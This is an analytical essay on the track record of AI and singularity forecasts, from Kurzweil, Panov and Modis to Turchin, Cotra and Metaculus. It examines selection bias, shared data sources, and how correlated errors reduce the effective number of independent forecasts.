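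A period also looks crowded if someone chooses it after seeing the dates. If fifteen dates were scattered at random over this century, a 21-year period chosen in advance would contain three on average, while the most crowded 21-year period would typically contain about six. The period from 2030 to 2050 contains five of the fifteen forecasts. Moving it three years earlier, to 2027–2047, raises the count to eight, without counting Turchin's "before 2030". Eight is more than the six or so that chance would typically put in the most crowded period, but the excess is much smaller than a comparison with three suggests.

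Other forecasts are never recorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a collector will record their dates. The others will describe a world without AI and probably give no date. Surveys partly avoid this problem because they include people who have nothing exciting to announce. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, by around a decade.

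### How Kurzweil and other futurists did

Kurzweil is one of the few forecasters with enough old predictions for specific years to grade. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. He judged 89 of 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. On a longer list of 147 predictions, he scored 86%.

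Armstrong was dissatisfied with the accuracy ratings he had found online, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he recruited nine volunteers to rate 172 of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Volunteers from a separate website gave lower ratings. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 assessors and 105 predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

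| Predictions for | Assessors | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil himself | 94% | At most 6% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Volunteers from a separate website | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Armstrong regards even 30% as much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific and unusual. For 2019, Kurzweil correctly predicted that people would use almost unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded nearly everything they did. His worst misses concerned virtual reality, where he expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could not tell whether a caller was in the room.

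The percentages depend heavily on how the assessors count. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the prediction scored 50% even though the part that mattered was wrong. Many of the predictions also depend on the same assumption about computer prices, so they tend to succeed or fail together. There is also no baseline, because nobody asked ordinary readers in 1999 to make the same forecasts.

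According to a reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. For example, speech recognition and live translation became good enough only shortly before 2019, roughly when he had expected, although little in the software of 1999 suggested that they would. His record on software makes his date of 2029 for human-level AI more credible than his overall record does. His date for the singularity depends on brain implants and much cheaper computers, areas where his record is poor.

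Other futurists have poor records too. A much stricter review, which took its subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found accuracy rates of 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business forecaster Patrick Dixon. Most of the others had made predictions too vague or too distant to grade. The weakest forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew little about, and did not study their failures. People with deep knowledge of one industry, including the early leaders of Microsoft, had a much better record. But the reviewer chose these successful forecasters from memory, which favours people who turned out to be right.

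Several dates for AI itself have also expired. In 2008, computers reached the power that Moravec had projected for 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's early date for the singularity was 2021. He later gave a range of 2005 to 2020, having widened his real guess of 2008 to 2015 until a date outside the range seemed unlikely. He has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Vladimir Shakirov's range for human-level AI, 2021 to 2026, ends this year. Panov's date of 2004 and von Foerster's of 2026 came from fitted curves and also failed.

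### Forecasts that were too slow

This list of failures is one-sided. Human-level AI has not arrived by any agreed standard, so every expired date for it was too early, and a forecast that is too late cannot fail until the event happens. Checking whether forecasters also predict dates that are too late requires looking at smaller achievements that AI has already reached.

In 2016 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones, such as winning the World Series of Poker. Alexander (2023) later checked these estimates in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, and found that six were too early and six too late, usually by only a little. But he adds that when AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, respondents often misjudged milestones that AI had already reached. In 2023 they still expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until 2025, though it could probably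 do so already. Superforecasters and specialists also underestimated AI's results at the mathematical olympiad and the growth of time horizons.

Cotra's 2020 forecast is the clearest long-range example, though the event it predicts has not happened yet. Her median of around 2050 now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten credits Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, with seeing part of the problem in 2022. He objected that the model treated poorly known quantities, such as the pace of algorithmic progress, as fixed numbers, which made its range of dates too narrow. However, Cotra did let readers change these numbers.

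The heads of AI companies have erred the other way, by being too optimistic, but 80,000 Hours still counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress. They have commercial reasons to predict rapid success, but they also see new systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours expects progress to take longer than they say, perhaps by only a few years.

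## Shared data and assumptions among the forecasts

Forecasts can also agree because the forecasters used the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) illustrates this with analysts who predict that a company will default on its debts. Three analysts might base that prediction on the company's audited accounts, payment data from its banks and interviews with its suppliers. Three others might write different, detailed arguments from a single credit-rating report. Readers would see three matching predictions in both cases, but the rating report is only one piece of evidence. Bara proves that, in general, nobody can distinguish the two cases from the predictions alone, so judging how strongly agreement supports a forecast date requires tracing where each forecaster got the data.

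### Two lists with no common source

The milestone lists behind the dates 2027 and 2029 have the strongest case for being independent of each other. Modis published his list in 2002, and Panov presented his at a Moscow seminar in November 2003. Korotayev corresponded with both men and reports that neither knew of the other's work. Panov read Modis's article only in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him.

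Korotayev also compared the sources that they consulted:

| | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Russian works | 0 | 18 |
| Western works in Russian translation | 0 | 9 |
| Western sources in English | 11 | 3 |
| Examples | *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a museum's timeline, a private communication from a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist | Soviet encyclopaedia articles on the Stone Age, works on fossils, Kapitza |

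Modis's list and the Russian version of Panov's have no sources in common. Korotayev based his calculation on the Russian version because Panov added nine references when he published his results in English, including four articles from the *Britannica*, which Modis had also used. The contents of the two lists also differ.

This is good evidence that two people can independently find an acceleration in history. It is weaker evidence for the date, t*, because the most recent events affect t* the most, and the two lists are very similar for those events. Both have a milestone in 1950, and the next comes 45 years later in one list and 41 years later in the other.

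The choice of formula also affects the date more than the choice of list. Korotayev's formula gives 2027 for one list and 2029 for the other, but Panov's formula gives 2004 for the first list. If Korotayev had kept Panov's date for that list, the dates for the two lists would have been 25 years apart.

Separate sources can still share errors. When Bara had a language model read the same documents repeatedly, its mistakes had a correlation of 0.72 across readings. Modis and Panov were more independent of each other than those readings were, but both looked back from about the year 2000 and may have given recent decades too much weight.

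### Turchin's table of converging dates

Turchin makes a broader claim, that all projections of hyperbolic growth converge around 2030. He supports it with this table, slightly shortened here:

| Prediction | Original date | Updated date | Start of turbulence before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, 1960 | 2026 | – | – |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | 2030 | – |
| Panov and Diakonov, 1994 | 2004 | 2024 | 2021 |
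| Schmidhuber, 2006 | 2040 | 2036 | 2030 |
| Mean | 2019–2025 | 2030 | 2025 |

Turchin calls these projections independent, although his abstract describes his evidence as a whole only as "partly independent". Each row has a problem.

Von Foerster's row has no updated date, so the mean of 2030 comes from the other three. Turchin accepts that the population law stopped working as early as the 1960s. He suggests that a combined population of people and computers would still be growing very quickly, but does not calculate a date for it.

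Vinge did not fit a hyperbola. He based his original range of dates largely on computer hardware, which Turchin already counts as a separate kind of evidence, and his "updated" date is the last year of that range.

Turchin's update to Panov's date depends on events he chose by hand. He first extended Panov's rule from the revolutions of 1830 and 1950, which gave further revolutions in 1994 and 2011 and a singularity in 2021. He then looked for real events near those years. He replaced 1994 with 1991, around the end of the Cold War and the start of the Internet revolution, and 2011 with 2012, around the start of the neural-network revolution. With these dates, the rule puts the singularity at 2024.6, which has also passed.

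Choosing events because they are close to a predicted date leads to a similar prediction. If Turchin had kept 1991 but taken the 2020 pandemic as the next revolution, Panov's rule would have given 2037, or 2041 with the 2022 release of ChatGPT instead. Someone who wanted a date between 2030 and 2050 could therefore get one from the same rule by choosing the event.

Schmidhuber's forecast is not independent of Panov's because, as Turchin says, both used similar events. Turchin moves Schmidhuber's date from 2040 to 2036 without showing a calculation. The only related evidence he gives is that AI seems to have achieved superhuman visual recognition by 2020, as Schmidhuber had predicted.

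Without Vinge's forecast, the original dates are 2004, 2026 and 2040. Turchin's updates narrow the gap between the earliest and latest of these, Panov's and Schmidhuber's, from 36 years to 12, so most of the convergence comes from his adjustments. He also cites Korotayev's 2018 article as evidence of a convergence around 2027 to 2029, but that article reuses Panov's list and von Foerster's population curve.

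### Who used whose data

Korotayev's date of 2029 comes from Modis's list by way of Kurzweil, who took his "canonical milestones" from a magazine article Modis published in 2003. Korotayev found another chart in Kurzweil's book slightly more convincing, but he could not find the source of its data. The magazine article contained an apparent misprint that put the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago instead of 11,000. Korotayev corrected it using Modis's earlier academic article, but anyone who relied on the magazine alone would have copied the mistake.

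The sources for Panov's list include a 1994 work by the historian Igor Diakonov, whose name Turchin attaches to the forecast. They also include a 1996 work by Kapitza on the hyperbolic growth of world population, so the milestone and population forecasts are not entirely separate. Panov also used a 2004 work by Nazaretyan, who later wrote that Panov, Kurzweil and Graeme Snooks had studied the acceleration independently and from different sources. According to Turchin, however, Panov had partly based his work on Snooks.

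The economic forecasts also use population figures. Roodman's output series starts from four million people in 10,000 BCE, the same number Kremer gives for that date, and the ancient output figures that Johansen and Sornette used were estimated partly from population growth. So when Johansen and Sornette report the same critical date for population and the economy, they are partly comparing population with itself. Von Foerster and Yakovenko also based their population dates on largely the same centuries of data.

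Vinge relied on Moravec's forecasts of computer hardware, and Kurzweil used Moravec's work on the retina. Kurzweil's cautious estimate of the brain's speed was 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Turchin used the same figure in an article as the dangerous level of hardware, and Cotra assumed it for an AI comparable to the brain. They could have reached this figure independently from the same facts about neurons, but if those facts are a poor guide to the computation that intelligence needs, all three will be wrong in the same direction.

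Models with different starting points can still share a large component. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", published in 2023, estimates without reference to the brain how much computation a language model would need to write scientific papers that a judge could not tell from human ones. Its median date for transformative AI was 2033, compared with about 2050 in Cotra's report. Both dates also depend on forecasts of chip prices, research budgets and the efficiency of algorithms, which are used to estimate when developers could afford the computation. If computing power grows more slowly than expected, both dates will be too early.

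Published forecasts also influence surveys and forecasting platforms. AI researchers can read Kurzweil before they answer a questionnaire, and Metaculus users can see the community's forecast. Turchin, in turn, used four expert surveys and a Metaculus forecast as evidence for his own date. Respondents seldom say where their dates came from, so it is hard to measure how much people borrow.

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts before they report their own. Suppose three equally reliable experts, working separately, arrive at 2030, 2040 and 2050. If they then share their dates and average them, all three will report 2040. Their agreement adds no evidence to the three original estimates, but the date reflects all of them. If two of the experts had no estimate and copied a colleague's 2040, the reports would look the same but contain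 only one person's evidence.

The next table shows the main inputs to each forecast. "Partly" marks a minor or indirect input.

| Forecast | Population | Milestones | Computing trend | Brain estimate | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, 2026 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| *The Limits to Growth*, by about 2050 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Taagepera, 2005 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Vinge, 2005–2030 | – | – | Yes | Moravec's | Partly |
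| Johansen and Sornette, 2052 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Panov, 2004 | Partly | Yes | – | – | – |
| Kurzweil, 2029 | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Kurzweil, 2045 | As a count of brains | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Schmidhuber, about 2040 | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Korotayev, 2027 | Partly | Panov's | – | – | – |
| Korotayev, 2029 | – | Modis's | – | – | – |
| Roodman, 2047 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Cotra, about 2050 | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
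| Turchin, before 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey, 2047 | – | – | Partly | – | Yes |
| Metaculus, 2032 | – | – | Partly | – | Yes |

Turchin's forecast has an entry in every column because it combines other forecasts, so it should not count as separate from them. Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 is the only other one that uses both population and computing, and it uses population only to count brains. The recent forecasts based on time horizons would need a separate column for measured AI performance. But AI performance has risen largely because developers spent more on computing, so errors about the computing trend could affect these forecasts too.

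Sharing data is a problem only to the extent that the data, or how people use them, may be wrong. Everyone who studies population uses roughly the same figure for 1950, and it is accurate enough not to distort the forecast dates. Assuming that a trend will continue is far riskier, and most forecasters in each group do so for the same trend.

### The effective number of forecasts

The effective number of forecasts is how many fully independent forecasts would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. Suppose that n forecasts are equally reliable, that the error of each has variance σ², and that the errors of any two have an average correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is

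σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m independent forecasts, it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Each forecast counts in full if the forecasts' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but the whole set counts as one forecast if the errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1). With r = 0.5, ten forecasts count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper bounds on the precision of sets of dependent forecasts "tend to be remarkably low".

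| Average correlation r | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 15 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Any number of forecasts is equivalent to at most 1/r independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives this limit for experts who give probabilities. If r is 0.5, even a hundred forecasts are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

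The value of r is a judgement. Statisticians can measure the correlation between weather forecasters' errors because they have thousands of days to compare, but human-level AI will arrive at most once. Observers also cannot infer r from how close the forecasts are, because a shared error moves all the dates together. The variance among the forecasts is, on average, only σ²(1 − r).

When forecasts have correlated errors, their spread understates the typical error of each one, and averaging them removes less of that error. Suppose ten forecast dates have a standard deviation of ten years. Someone who treats them as independent will calculate a standard error of 10/√10, or about three years, for their average. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the typical error of a single forecast is about 14 years, and the standard error of the average is about 10.5 years.

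A single value of r also hides the fact that some forecasts are more closely correlated than others. Suppose that twelve forecasts belong to four families of three, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family and 0.2 between families. Together they are worth about 2.7 independent forecasts. Adding three more forecasts to one family lowers that number to 2.6, because the simple average now gives that family too much weight. More forecasts of a popular kind can therefore make an average less informative.

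*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains another weakness of simple averages, which arises when experts share some information but also have some of their own. Suppose that two people would both have guessed 2060 without any evidence. Evidence that both have seen moves each forecast 20 years earlier. Private evidence moves the first person's forecast another six years earlier and the second person's another four. Their forecasts are then 2034 and 2036, which average 2035. If the pieces of evidence are independent and their effects add up, someone who knew all of them would forecast 2030. The average is later because it counts the shared evidence in full but each person's private evidence only by half.

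Correlation among the forecasts is a reason to be less certain of a date, but it does not show whether the date is too early or too late. Judging that requires knowing which data and assumptions the forecasters share and what each of them knows separately. A forecaster who has seen a company's unreleased AI systems may add more information to the average than ten others who all extrapolated the same public chart.

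Bara cites experiments by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019), who found that people systematically count information from a common source more than once. In his own experiments, he had a language model write between one and 32 reports on the same evidence, then combined them as if they were independent. The calculated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32. When he kept the number of reports fixed and increased the number of separate sources behind them, the overconfidence disappeared.

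Bara also found that superficial differences between reports are a poor guide to their origin. He tried a method that removes duplicates by comparing the reports. The number of distinct groups it found changed greatly when the reports presented their evidence differently, but hardly changed when the true number of sources changed fourfold. Similarly, a plot of world population and a list of fossils and inventions look like separate evidence, even when one of the list's sources is a study of population growth.

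### A common cause or a coincidence

The population and computing forecasts share little data, so if their dates agree, growth in population and computing power might have a common cause. In Kremer's theory, a larger population produces more inventions, including computers. Kurzweil expects each generation of technology to help create the next. On either view, the two kinds of growth could be part of the same long-term acceleration.

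A common cause of growth would not by itself produce a common date. Von Foerster's date depends on the size of the population and how fast it was growing. A date from computing depends on how many calculations a brain performs and on a chosen sum of money, which play no role in the population theory. The computing date falls between 2030 and 2050 because the chosen sum is $1,000, about the price of a home computer. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.5 years, $1,000 buys enough to match Kurzweil's estimate for a brain in 2040, but $1 billion would have bought the same amount in 2010.

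The recent history of the two trends also suggests separate causes. Population growth stopped following the hyperbola in the early 1970s, but the price of computing kept falling quickly for another fifty years. Growth in the number of researchers could have made up for slower population growth, as Bloom's data on the United States suggest. In that case, though, computing depended on the number of researchers and how much companies invested, not directly on the number of births.

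The dates are therefore probably close mostly by chance, and the coincidence is not very surprising. If the computing date were equally likely to fall anywhere from 2010 to 2050, depending on the budget, it would have a 50% chance of falling within ten years of 2027.

It is harder to tell whether the population and milestone forecasts are independent. In a footnote, Korotayev attributes their shared date of 2027 largely to coincidence and notes that the population calculation is more than fifty years older than his own analysis of Panov's list. But in an appendix to the same article, he argues that it is "by no means a coincidence" that population and the rate of milestones follow the same law.

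The appendix relies on Fomin's finding that population grows by about the same factor α between one revolution and the next. If n is the number of revolutions so far and k is a constant, population is

N = k·αⁿ

Combining this with the hyperbola N = C/(t* − t), taking logarithms and differentiating gives the rate of revolutions:

dn/dt = (1/ln α) / (t* − t)

Both formulas have the same singularity date t*, but finding 2027 twice adds much less confidence than it seems to. If Fomin's relation is a law, the two dates have to match, but population and milestones then measure one process and should not count as two pieces of evidence for its date. If the relation is not a law, they may be separate evidence, but the exact match is luck.

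### After the population trend broke

The end of hyperbolic population growth affects the other forecasts to very different degrees. Von Foerster's date and Johansen and Sornette's date lose their main support because both extend a trend that has ended. Roodman's 2047 date is based on economic output, which has kept growing, but that growth accelerated because more output led to more people. Without that effect, his date requires a substitute for the additional people, such as AI that does research.

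If Fomin's relation holds, the rate of revolutions in the milestone forecasts should also have stopped following its hyperbola in the 1970s, so it cannot climb vertically in 2027 or 2029, as Korotayev also concludes. If the relation does not hold, those dates could still be right, but population data would no longer support them. That data was the best evidence against the suspicion that the lists of milestones merely reflect how people remember the past.

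Changing the population figure hardly affects the computing forecasts. Kurzweil assumed ten billion human brains for his 2045 date. Using the actual population of about 8.2 billion would bring the date forward by less than six months, even if computing power took 1.5 years to double. The survey and the Metaculus forecast do not depend on population growth in any obvious way.

Without the growth curves, Turchin's case is narrower and rests mainly on hardware, the size of neural networks and expert opinion. All three reflect progress in AI and the money spent on it, so they are probably more closely correlated with one another than with the population curve.

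Five original forecasts fall clearly between 2030 and 2050. Roodman's no longer has its original mechanism, and Schmidhuber's depends on a list of milestones. That leaves Kurzweil's 2045, the AI Impacts survey and the Metaculus forecast. If the correlation between each pair of these were 0.25, the three would count as two independent forecasts, and if it were 0.5, they would count as one and a half. All three will probably be too early if growth in computing power slows sharply around 2030 before AI reaches human level.
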